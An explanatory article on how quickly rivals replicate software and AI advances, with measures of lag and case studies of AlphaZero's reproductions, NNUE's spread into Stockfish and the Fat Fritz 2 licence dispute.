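# How quickly rivals copy software advances, and how long algorithmic leads last

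## What counts as copying a software advance, and how is a lead measured?

An algorithmic lead is the advantage a software developer has while its method is better than its rivals' methods. Developers have gained and lost such leads in chess and Go programs, SAT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true), commercial software and large AI models. A lead ends when a rival copies the method, works it out independently or finds another that works as well. Depending on what counts as a copy, the same lead can be measured as lasting seven months or nearly two years.

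### What an algorithmic advance is

An algorithmic advance is a new method, design or training technique that gives better results from the same hardware and data. For example, a chess program that discards hopeless moves sooner can look further ahead in the same time on the same processor. Buying more chips, buying better training data or hiring better engineers is not itself an algorithmic advance, though any of these may lead to one. The distinction matters because a rival can learn an idea in a conversation, but must acquire more hardware to match a hardware advantage.

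Researchers usually express algorithmic progress in AI as a saving in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a new technique lets a developer reach a level of performance with one unit of compute instead of three, the saving is a factor of three. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, calls this factor the compute efficiency gain. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by this gain. Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much better the model gets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both methods. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute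 needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

These figures include much besides algorithms. In the 2025 essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better training data accounts for a large part of them. A 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this at small scale. The experimenters trained models with every combination of yearly model recipes and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold efficiency gain from the data and a 3.7-fold gain from the recipes. They doubt that the ratio holds for large models, and note that much work on model design served to make bigger training runs possible.

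The effect of hardware is also hard to separate out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. By Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small training budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. The same software advance can therefore be worth more to a developer with more chips.

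*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) splits the performance of 809 language models into the effect of training compute, progress shared across the field, a part specific to each developer and a remainder specific to each model. The developer-specific part includes private techniques, but also good datasets, stronger models used as teachers and engineering skill, so a persistent developer-specific advantage doesn't prove that the developer has a secret algorithm.

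### What a follower can obtain

Replication means that a rival reaches the same performance by the same or an equivalent method, with or without the originator's help. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which presents case studies of how other organisations came to have models like OpenAI's GPT-3 of May 2020, uses the word only for training a model of identical design from scratch and scoring within two percent of the original on the same tests. By that standard, nobody replicated GPT-3 until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months later. But DeepMind had Gopher, a better model of the same general kind, after seven months. The looser definition suits the study of leads because a leader loses its advantage once a rival has an equivalent model, even if it isn't a replica.

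A follower may work from the finished program, the code, a written description of the method, or only proof that the result is possible.

Simply knowing that an advance works can help rivals a great deal. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seem to have lacked the insight that a language model on that scale would be so useful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put a lot of effort into something once another has shown that it works. The name refers to the running barrier that other athletes broke soon after Roger Bannister did.

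A written description saves the follower some of the search for what works. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that knowing all of a model's hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training) saves about 8% of the compute cost of replicating it, with a range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, used GPT-3's settings for GPT-NeoX-20B and may have finished two weeks sooner as a result.

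Code saves more time, at least for a small team. By the same analysis's guess, GPT-3's training code would have brought EleutherAI's model forward by two months (range one to six months) and Meta's by only two weeks (range one to six weeks), because Meta had more engineers, and more experienced ones, to write its own code. Code also doesn't always transfer easily between organisations, because each has to fit its training to its own hardware.

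A follower who obtains the finished program gets its full performance at once, without having replicated the method. For an AI model, the finished program is chiefly its weights, the parameters set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run and modify it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, or not at all. Running a downloaded model costs far less than making one. Rethink Priorities put the compute for a day's use of BLOOM, an open model similar to GPT-3, at $240, and the compute for the final training run of OPT-175B at $1.7 million. But weights reveal little about how to build the next model, and *Publication decisions for large language models* finds that openly published weights probably did not do much to speed up more advanced successors.

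Epoch AI points out that a rival who completely understood a new model on the day of its release would still lag behind, because training its own might take three months and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

### When the clock starts

A leader's advance can be dated from when its staff first had the result, when it announced the result, when it published the method, or when outsiders could use the product, and these dates can be months apart. Anthropic employees had an early version of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but released it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Going by the dates and scores in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the company launched a model of nearly the same level, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A rival that reached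 that level on 9 October would have a lag of seven and a half months measured from first internal use, six from the announcement and four from the launch of Fable 5.

OpenAI's o3 model is a milder case. OpenAI made its results public in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025. Papers are also delayed. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind published the Gopher paper nine months later than it could have. If the lags behind GPT-3 are measured from when OpenAI could have published the paper, they increase from 7 and 23 months to 11 and 27 months.

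The right date to measure from depends on the question. The internal date is the start of the period when the originator had the capability to itself, and the publication date is the natural start for measuring how fast a described method spreads. For a customer, only the release date matters. Using the same kind of date for leader and follower matters most. Comparing a leader's internal date with a follower's release date overstates the lag, because the follower also had its model in-house for a while before release. Outsiders seldom know the internal dates. scaling01 uses the April date for Mythos Preview because it has no internal dates for the other models. If leaders hold back finished work longer than followers do, public dates understate the true lead.

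The length of a lead also depends on who is waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the time between two releases from the time a particular actor needs to get an adequate substitute. A sophisticated attacker may find one through another channel while a defender is still working out how to pay for one and use it legally.

### Scales of performance

Game programs have a convenient scale in the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the share of points the stronger player should score, counting a draw as half, is

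E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. The formula also works in reverse, so a program that scores 64% in a long match is about 100 points stronger than its opponent under those conditions. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every player on a list would not change any prediction. For the same reason, one cannot compare ratings from two lists unless something links the lists.

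Most other software has no opponent to beat, so researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops distinguishing strong systems once they all score near the maximum. Developers can also tune a system to a well-known benchmark without improving it much at other tasks.

Epoch AI compares language models tested on different benchmarks by fitting one statistical model to the scores on many benchmarks and giving each language model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

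### Lag and capability gap

The frontier is the best performance any developer has shown by a given date. Lag is the calendar time between the leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the leader and the follower on a given date.

Suppose a closed model scores 60 on some test in January, a closed successor scores 70 in May, and an open model scores 60 in June. The capability gap in June is ten points. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level, which in June is five months. The forward-looking lag is the time between the leader reaching its current level of 70 and the follower matching it. In June, this lag is known only to be at least one month. If an open model scores 70 in December, the forward-looking lag from May will be seven months, and so will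 December's backward-looking lag, because both measure the time from May to December.

Until a rival closes the gap, any figure for the forward-looking lag is a forecast. Averaging only completed catch-ups avoids forecasting, but it leaves out every advance that no rival has matched yet, so if a leader pulled away for good, its best work would never be counted.

Real scores rarely match exactly, as the two 60s did. Had the open model scored 65 in June, it would have passed January's closed model but not May's, and the lag would be between one and five months. Drawing a straight line between the two closed models' scores gives an estimate of three months. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated the lag for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had just announced. Its provisional ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gave a backward-looking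 lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Extending the trend of Chinese models up to the estimated level of Mythos Preview gave a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14, but this estimate depends on the trend continuing.

The measured lag also depends on how close a rival must come to count as caught up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The lag also depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone.

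A follower's lag in time can stay constant while its gap in performance grows. A follower that stays five months behind a leader gaining 2.5 points a month trails by 12.5 points. If the leader's pace doubles and the lag stays at five months, the gap grows to 25 points. An advance that everyone adopts doesn't have to close the gap either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of a gain in efficiency. The access effect lets developers with less money reach a level they could not afford before. The performance effect lets everyone, including the richest, get more from their existing budget. When the follower reaches the old frontier, the leader has already used the same advance to go further.

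### Why the length of a lead matters

With short leads, more people can use the software's capabilities sooner, including the dangerous ones. Short leads also matter for who ends up in control of advanced AI. Some people fear that a single jump in capability could let one developer dominate all its rivals, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. If rivals usually match an advance within months, a single jump is less likely to put a developer permanently ahead, because the developer has only those months to turn it into something they cannot copy.

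## How quickly was AlphaZero reproduced outside DeepMind?

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned Go purely by playing against itself. The AlphaZero paper followed in December and applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The papers explained the method, but DeepMind released neither program. Facebook had a Go program that beat top professionals within seven months of the AlphaGo Zero paper. A volunteer project won the leading computer chess tournament 17 months after the AlphaZero paper.

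### How the programs learn

Each program has a single neural network that takes a board position s as input. The network outputs a probability p(a) for each legal move a and a number v, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. In the version that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each line starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

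Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result the network has predicted for positions that follow move a. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the total visits are the sum of N over all moves from that position. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had few tries, and the constant c sets its weight. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the program updates the averages for every move along the line. AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move in training. Each move's share of the visits then becomes its new probability in π.

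The program plays both sides of a game this way until it ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. For every position in the game it stores s, π and z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small so the network does not memorise its games. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

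This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so each round of training improves the network, which in turn improves the next searches. The search still matters after training. The strongest AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

AlphaZero dropped a slow step from AlphaGo Zero's training. AlphaGo Zero had tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new network for self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero always used the newest network for self-play.

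### The matches with Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, a version of the open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which put it about 100 Elo points ahead.

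Chess players objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. According to chess24, critics thought Stockfish had too little memory for storing analysed positions, ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and couldn't manage its time because each move was fixed at one minute. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book (a stored library of good opening moves). He still expected AlphaZero to win under fairer conditions, but by a smaller margin.

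DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018 and published it that December. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish 8 ran on 44 cores, as in the TCEC final, and ChessBase put its memory for stored positions at 32 gigabytes, up from one. In 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score was therefore (155 + 839/2) / 1,000 = 57.45%, and the formula for Elo ratings gives

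D = 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52 points

ChessBase reported a margin of 104 points, but this does not match the published score. AlphaZero's Elo lead was about half what it had been in 2017, as Nakamura's objection would suggest. AlphaZero won 96% of the decisive games, but its lead looks small because so many top-level chess games end in draws, which narrow the rating gap.

AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, and it beat Stockfish 8 with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. These results answer the main objections, but the hardware remains hard to compare because Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and AlphaZero ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

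### What outsiders had to work with

DeepMind published the network design, the search rule, the loss function and some of the games, but neither its code nor its trained weights. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's account of its own reproduction, lists several details that DeepMind's papers omitted or left unclear, including the constant c in the search rule, the number of recent games from which AlphaZero learned, and the hardware that produced AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. DeepMind did not release pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-code form, until December 2018, when the main reproductions were well under way.

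Computing power was the larger obstacle. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play training games and a smaller number of newer ones to train the network. The papers differ on whether that number was 64 or 16. Training took about 9 hours for chess and, in the 2018 version, 13 days for Go. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play the chess games and almost 180 years for the Go games.

### Copies in Go

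The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero's code on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He had already written a strong Go program and needed only the paper to write this one. But the code was useless without trained weights, and he estimated that recomputing DeepMind's would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware, so he asked volunteers to share the computation.

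Facebook had enough hardware of its own. Tian and Zitnick (2018) write in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that they started the project in early 2018, and they released the code and trained network on 2 May. By then, ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, a record that later grew to 20–0. It ran on one graphics processor (GPU) with 50 seconds per move, while the humans had unlimited time. It also won 198 of 200 games against a week-old version of Leela Zero. Facebook had first announced 200–0, but Leela Zero's developers noticed a problem, and Leela Zero turned out to have been getting less time than intended.

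The release helped the other followers. Leela Zero added games played by Facebook's networks to its training data, and its later networks were stronger than Facebook's. By early 2019, other groups had also built several proprietary copies and some open-source ones, including PhoenixGo from the Chinese company Tencent.

Facebook released a superhuman Go program six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, but reaching DeepMind's level may have taken longer. AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program, had beaten top professionals 60–0 and then lost 89 of 100 games to the strongest AlphaGo Zero, so a perfect record against humans is weak evidence of which of two superhuman programs is better. In February 2019 Facebook released a network retrained from scratch, about 150 Elo points stronger than its first (Facebook, 2019). Tian and colleagues called it "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's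 networks of the same size, but AlphaGo Zero's strongest network was twice as deep. Outsiders couldn't test the comparison with a match because they had no access to DeepMind's programs.

Measuring from the publication date also understates DeepMind's lead. AlphaGo Master, which played its 60 games in January 2017, already had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, although its training started from human games. Facebook's first release came 16 months after Master's games.

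### Volunteers and Leela Chess Zero

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, adapted Leela Zero to chess and released Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, five weeks after the first AlphaZero paper. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, volunteers' computers download the latest network from a central server, have it play against itself and upload the games. Once enough games have arrived, the project trains a new network on them and sends it to the volunteers.

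This arrangement suits the method because self-play games don't depend on one another, so thousands of scattered machines can play them without exchanging anything during a game. Only the training needs a central machine, and it is a small part of the computation. DeepMind's 2017 set-up used about 99% of its chips only for self-play. Some volunteers can also use a slightly outdated network without much effect. Facebook's training data typically mixed games from more than 25 successive networks, and Tian and colleagues found only a mild effect even when the network changed in the middle of a game.

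Volunteers had less computing power, so the work took months instead of hours. Leela Chess Zero played its first TCEC season in April 2018. In August it won the fourth division and came third in the next one up. In the season from November 2018 to February 2019, it won the third, second and first divisions and reached the final against Stockfish, which it lost 50½ to 49½. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½ in the next final, the first time a neural-network program won the TCEC final.

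Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in a TCEC match 17 months after the first AlphaZero paper, but it may have matched AlphaZero earlier. AlphaZero had played Stockfish 8, while Leela faced a newer version and had almost beaten a newer version in February 2019. The two programs' margins over Stockfish are not comparable, because TCEC games start from chosen opening positions, many of them unbalanced, which lead to more decisive games.

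### Missing details and bugs

Some of the delay came from bugs that working code from DeepMind might have prevented. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) notes that bugs slowed learning during the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run.

Facebook's team also had several problems. It once accidentally gave the move-probability term of the loss 1/362 of its proper weight. The program still reached about the level of a good amateur, but then improved extremely slowly. Such a mistake is hard to spot because the program does learn, just less than it should. Another problem came from batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using running averages. As the network changed, these averages became outdated and weakened its play. The team fixed this by recalculating them after every 1,000 training steps.

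The team also had to find the unpublished settings by experiment. They tried values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 for the constant c in shortened training runs, and 1.5 clearly worked best. Another constant keeps parallel searches from all exploring the same line. With the worst value they tried for it, the program won 22% of games against the version using their default. They had changed the code so often while training their first network that they could not reproduce that network themselves.

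DeepMind's second paper, on AlphaZero, saved Facebook some time. Facebook had begun with AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which self-play stopped and restarted whenever a new network passed its test. Switching to AlphaZero's continuous procedure produced games more than five times as fast on the same hardware. In a small comparison of two networks trained for 12 hours each, the one trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the one trained with AlphaGo Zero's by 100 games to 0.

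### KataGo's savings

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, copied AlphaZero's method and improved on it. Its main run used about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. The final network of Facebook's ELF OpenGo had taken about 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip, roughly 50 times as much, yet KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. Wu estimated that KataGo used about a tenth as much computation as Leela Zero.

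To see where the savings came from, Wu retrained KataGo for about two days at a time, each time without one technique, and measured how much longer it would have taken to match the full version's progress.

| Technique | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying search length | Most moves get a quick search, and only the fully searched moves train the move probabilities | 1.37 times |
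| Forced exploration | The search gives unlikely moves a minimum number of tries, then removes the wasted ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Parts of the network receive a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | The network learns who will own each point, and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 times |
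| Go-specific inputs and rules | The program supplies facts such as which stones are capturable | 1.55 times |

These factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu thinks this understates their combined effect, since several techniques helped more as the runs went on. Wu also attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. The 50-fold figure compares KataGo with Facebook's reproduction, so the saving over DeepMind's own system has not been measured.

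Several of these ideas came from other followers or from older work. Facebook's Go program Darkforest had predicted the opponent's reply, and researchers in Taiwan had tried predicting territory. Some of the savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest practical model, but cautions that the best way to divide computing time in Go may not be the best in chess.

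KataGo's developers later used far more computing power to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts one of these training runs at 6,730 GPU-days and estimates that a later network, which volunteers helped train, took at least 15,881.

### A leader that stopped moving

DeepMind stopped competing in these games and turned to other problems, including protein folding and the video game StarCraft II. The followers' lags therefore measure how long they took to reach a fixed target. They would have needed longer to catch up if DeepMind had kept improving its Go program.

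DeepMind rated AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, at 4,858 points and the strongest AlphaGo Zero, from that October, at 5,185, a gain of about 36 points a month. At that pace, DeepMind would have gained roughly another 235 points before Facebook's first release, enough to score about 79% against its own October version. The pace might well have slowed further, since DeepMind had gained more than 1,100 points in the ten months before January 2017.

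Stockfish kept improving, and Leela Chess Zero's lead over it did not last. Leela finished third in the premier division in September 2019, won the final again in April 2020 and lost the next one to Stockfish. Soon afterwards, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE, to their engine.

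## How did Stockfish and other chess engines take up neural evaluation?

Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020, 32 months after the first AlphaZero paper. The design came not from AlphaZero but from shogi, where the programmer Yu Nasu had made a network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Chess programmers took more than two years to pick up Nasu's idea, but most other leading engines followed within about a year of Stockfish.

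### Too slow for alpha-beta search

Stockfish chooses its moves by alpha-beta search. It looks at its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth, assuming both sides choose their best move. It stops analyzing a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined.

At the end of each line of play, an evaluation function gives the position a score. Before 2020, Stockfish's evaluation function was a very fast formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) cites DeepMind's figures of 70 million positions a second for Stockfish 8 and 80,000 for AlphaZero, even with AlphaZero's special chips. AlphaZero could search so few because its network also picked out the moves worth exploring. With a network that slow, an alpha-beta search could look only a few moves ahead. An earlier program, DeepChess,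 combined alpha-beta search with a neural network and reached grandmaster strength, but never came close to the best conventional engines.

A network could help Stockfish if it judged positions better than the hand-written formula did, by enough to make up for the slower search. It didn't need to be as good as AlphaZero's network.

### How NNUE works

Nasu (2018) described such a network in *EUNN* and called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Most strong shogi programs at the time scored a position by adding up learned weights, one for each group of three pieces that included a king. After a move, they subtracted the weights of the groups that had disappeared and added those of the new ones, which was much faster than recomputing the whole sum. But a plain sum cannot express that a placement of pieces is useful in one situation and pointless in another. Nasu kept the fast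 update and fed its result into a small neural network, which can represent such differences.

In the chess version, each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact about one king and one other piece, such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on b1". The king can be on any of 64 squares, and the other piece can be any of 10 kinds (five of each colour) on any of 64 squares, which gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. The program keeps two lists of these inputs, one from each player's point of view. At most 30 inputs in a list are on at once, because a chess game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings.

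Each input j has a column of 256 weights, W(j). For each player, the program adds up the columns of all the inputs that are on, together with a fixed column b:

v = b + Σ W(j)

Programmers call this stored list of 256 numbers the accumulator. After a move, the program doesn't compute it afresh but uses

v(new) = v(old) − Σ W(inputs that went off) + Σ W(inputs that came on)

The program then joins the two accumulators into 512 numbers, starting with the accumulator of the player whose turn it is. It replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, then passes the result through two layers of 32 units each to a single output, the score. Without this clipping, the whole network would reduce to another plain sum.

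### The arithmetic of one move

Suppose White opens by moving a knight from b1 to c3. In White's list, the input for "my king is on e1 and my knight is on b1" turns off, and the matching input for c3 turns on. Two inputs also change in Black's list, which pairs Black's king on e8 with the square of the enemy knight. The program therefore subtracts two columns of weights and adds two others, which takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions. Recomputing both accumulators from scratch would take 60 columns and 15,360 additions, 15 times as many. Multiplying every weight by its input, including the zeros, would take about 21 million multiplications.

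The later layers have no such shortcut and need 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications for every position, more than updating the accumulators takes. Nasu therefore kept these layers small and stored their weights as 8-bit integers. A modern processor can multiply 32 of these integers with one instruction, as *Neural Networks for Chess* explains.

A king move takes more computation. Every input in a player's list depends on where that player's king stands, so the program has to rebuild that player's accumulator completely. The opponent's accumulator stays the same, because neither list includes the enemy king among the other pieces. Kings seldom move before the endgame, so the program rarely has to do a complete rebuild.

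Nasu sized the network so that the shogi program could examine about as many positions per second as it had with its old evaluation. The paper gave no test results and referred readers to the program's performance at the upcoming World Computer Shogi Championship.

### From shogi to Stockfish

In his paper, dated 28 April 2018, Nasu promised to release the source code. Motohiro Isozaki then worked with him to build NNUE into YaneuraOu, an open-source shogi engine, which won the world championship in 2019. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, YaneuraOu's search was adapted from Stockfish's, so NNUE was already working in an engine closely related to Stockfish.

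An experimental port to Stockfish followed in 2019. *Neural Networks for Chess* credits it to Isozaki, who had used Stockfish's code and wanted to give something back. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* jointly credits Isozaki, Nasu and Hisayori Noda for the port and the original method. Noda, who had been on a shogi team with Nasu, also provided tools for training chess networks. The ported network still had a few unneeded inputs from shogi.

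Few chess programmers noticed Nasu's paper at first. It was in Japanese apart from its abstract, and it wasn't clear that inputs built around the king would suit chess. In shogi, players build elaborate fortresses around their kings, and captured pieces can return to the board to attack them. Interest grew quickly after a chess version was released in May 2020, and the developers merged NNUE into Stockfish on 6 August. The merge came 27 months after the paper, a delay that had little to do with secrecy, but only about three months after the chess release.

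Users of the August version had to download a network and switch it on. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, included the network in the program file and used NNUE by default. For a while the program kept its hand-written formula for positions where one side had much more material, because speed mattered more there. *Stockfish NNUE* puts the speed gain at up to 10%. The developers removed the formula in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. By then the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

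### How much stronger Stockfish became

Before the merge, the developers played the two evaluations against each other in two matches. In the first, each side had 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and used one processor thread. The NNUE version won 24,193 of 60,000 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or an advantage of 92.8 Elo points with a margin of error of 2.1. In the second match, of 40,000 games, each side had twice the time and eight threads, and NNUE's advantage was 89.5 points.

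The neural network slowed Stockfish's search, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new version's speed at more than 50 million positions a second, half the former rate.

The gain looked much smaller against Leela Chess Zero, the volunteers' copy of AlphaZero. Stockfish beat Leela 53½ to 46½ with its hand-written evaluation in the TCEC final that ended in July 2020, and 54½ to 45½ with NNUE in the next final. By the Elo formula, its lead rose from about 24 points to 31. But Leela had also improved, and the two matches used different openings and much longer games than Stockfish's own tests, so they do not isolate the effect of the network. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a grandmaster-level commentary on the second final, reports that Stockfish now played some moves typical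 of neural-network programs, such as an early advance of the rook's pawn.

### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers could quickly tell that the network was an improvement because they already had a trusted way to test changes. Fishtest, which Gary Linscott created before starting Leela Chess Zero, distributes test games to volunteers' computers. A version of Stockfish with the proposed change plays the current version thousands of times, and the developers adopt the change if it passes this test.

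Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It compares two hypotheses, for example that a change adds nothing and that it adds two points on Fishtest's rating scale. As results come in, it calculates

LLR = ln [P(results if the gain is 2) / P(results if the gain is 0)]

The change passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, each kind of mistake has a probability of about 5%. A clearly good or bad change needs few games, which leaves more computing time for the doubtful ones.

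The method can detect very small gains. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reproduces the record of a change to the network's inputs that passed after 63,424 fast games, 27,876 slower games and 12,458 even slower ones. By the Elo formula, the scores in these three sets of games correspond to gains of about 2, 4 and 7 points. Without so many games, the developers could not have distinguished the smallest gain from luck.

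Volunteers could also easily improve the network without touching Stockfish's code, because it was a file of weights that they could train at home and submit to Fishtest. Two volunteers supplied the first networks. Reproducing AlphaZero had required thousands of processors' worth of self-play, but an NNUE network could learn from positions an existing engine had already scored. The first chess networks learned to predict the scores Stockfish gave millions of positions after a moderately deep search.

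### How other engines followed

Komodo, a commercial rival, had a neural version called Dragon on sale in November 2020, three months after the merge. Stockfish's licence did not allow Komodo's developers to include Stockfish code in their closed-source engine, but they could still use the published idea. Dragon, competing as KomodoDragon, reached the TCEC final in early 2022 and lost to Stockfish 59½ to 40½. In 2021 a joking post on Leela Chess Zero's blog said that almost all the top engines now had an NNUE implementation.

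Later adopters had even less to build, because *bullet*, an open-source program for training these networks, comes with ready-made examples. According to its documentation, most users just copy the code and adapt one of the examples.

Stockfish's developers have copied from their rivals too. Leela's network is too slow for alpha-beta search, but it judges positions well, so they train Stockfish's smaller network on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In announcing version 18, they mentioned more than 100 billion positions of evaluation data from Leela. For version 19, they say they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. Leela's developers thus supplied the training and computation for a slow network, and Stockfish's users got part of the benefit on ordinary processors.

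Smaller engines have also contributed to Stockfish. The change that passed Fishtest in November 2025 gave the network "threat inputs", which encode which pieces attack which others. Developers of the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess had tried the idea first, and PlentyChess's developer co-authored the Stockfish version. The work took more than half a year and over 11,000 messages in one discussion thread. Fishtest could measure the result quickly, but developers still had to make the threat inputs fast enough to be worth using.

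### Fat Fritz 2

Stockfish's open code also allowed a company to sell the engine as something new. In February 2021 ChessBase, the German publisher of the Fritz chess programs, began selling Fat Fritz 2. It was Stockfish with a larger NNUE network, which ChessBase contributor Albert Silver had trained, and few other changes.

Stockfish's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone sell a changed copy, but the seller must offer buyers the source code and pass on the same rights to copy and modify it. Stockfish's developers argued that ChessBase had not met these conditions and had hidden the program's origin from its customers. They declared ChessBase's licence terminated and sued the company in Munich in July 2021.

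The two sides settled in November 2022, twenty-one months after the product went on sale. ChessBase agreed to stop selling programs containing Stockfish code for a year and to appoint someone to oversee its compliance with free-software licences. *Neural Networks for Chess* calls such lawsuits expensive and risky, which limits how much the licence protects a volunteer project in practice. But Stockfish's developers never objected to copying as such. Isozaki had built YaneuraOu on Stockfish under the same licence, and NNUE reached Stockfish partly as a result.

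### Who leads now

Stockfish has won all twelve TCEC finals since mid-2020, most of them against Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results. This selection includes the last final before NNUE and one of the two closest since.

| Final | Opponent | Stockfish's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | Leela Chess Zero | 53½ |
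| August–October 2020 | Leela Chess Zero | 54½ |
| January–April 2022 | KomodoDragon | 59½ |
| August–October 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 52 |
| June–September 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 57½ |
| January–April 2026 | Reckless | 59 |

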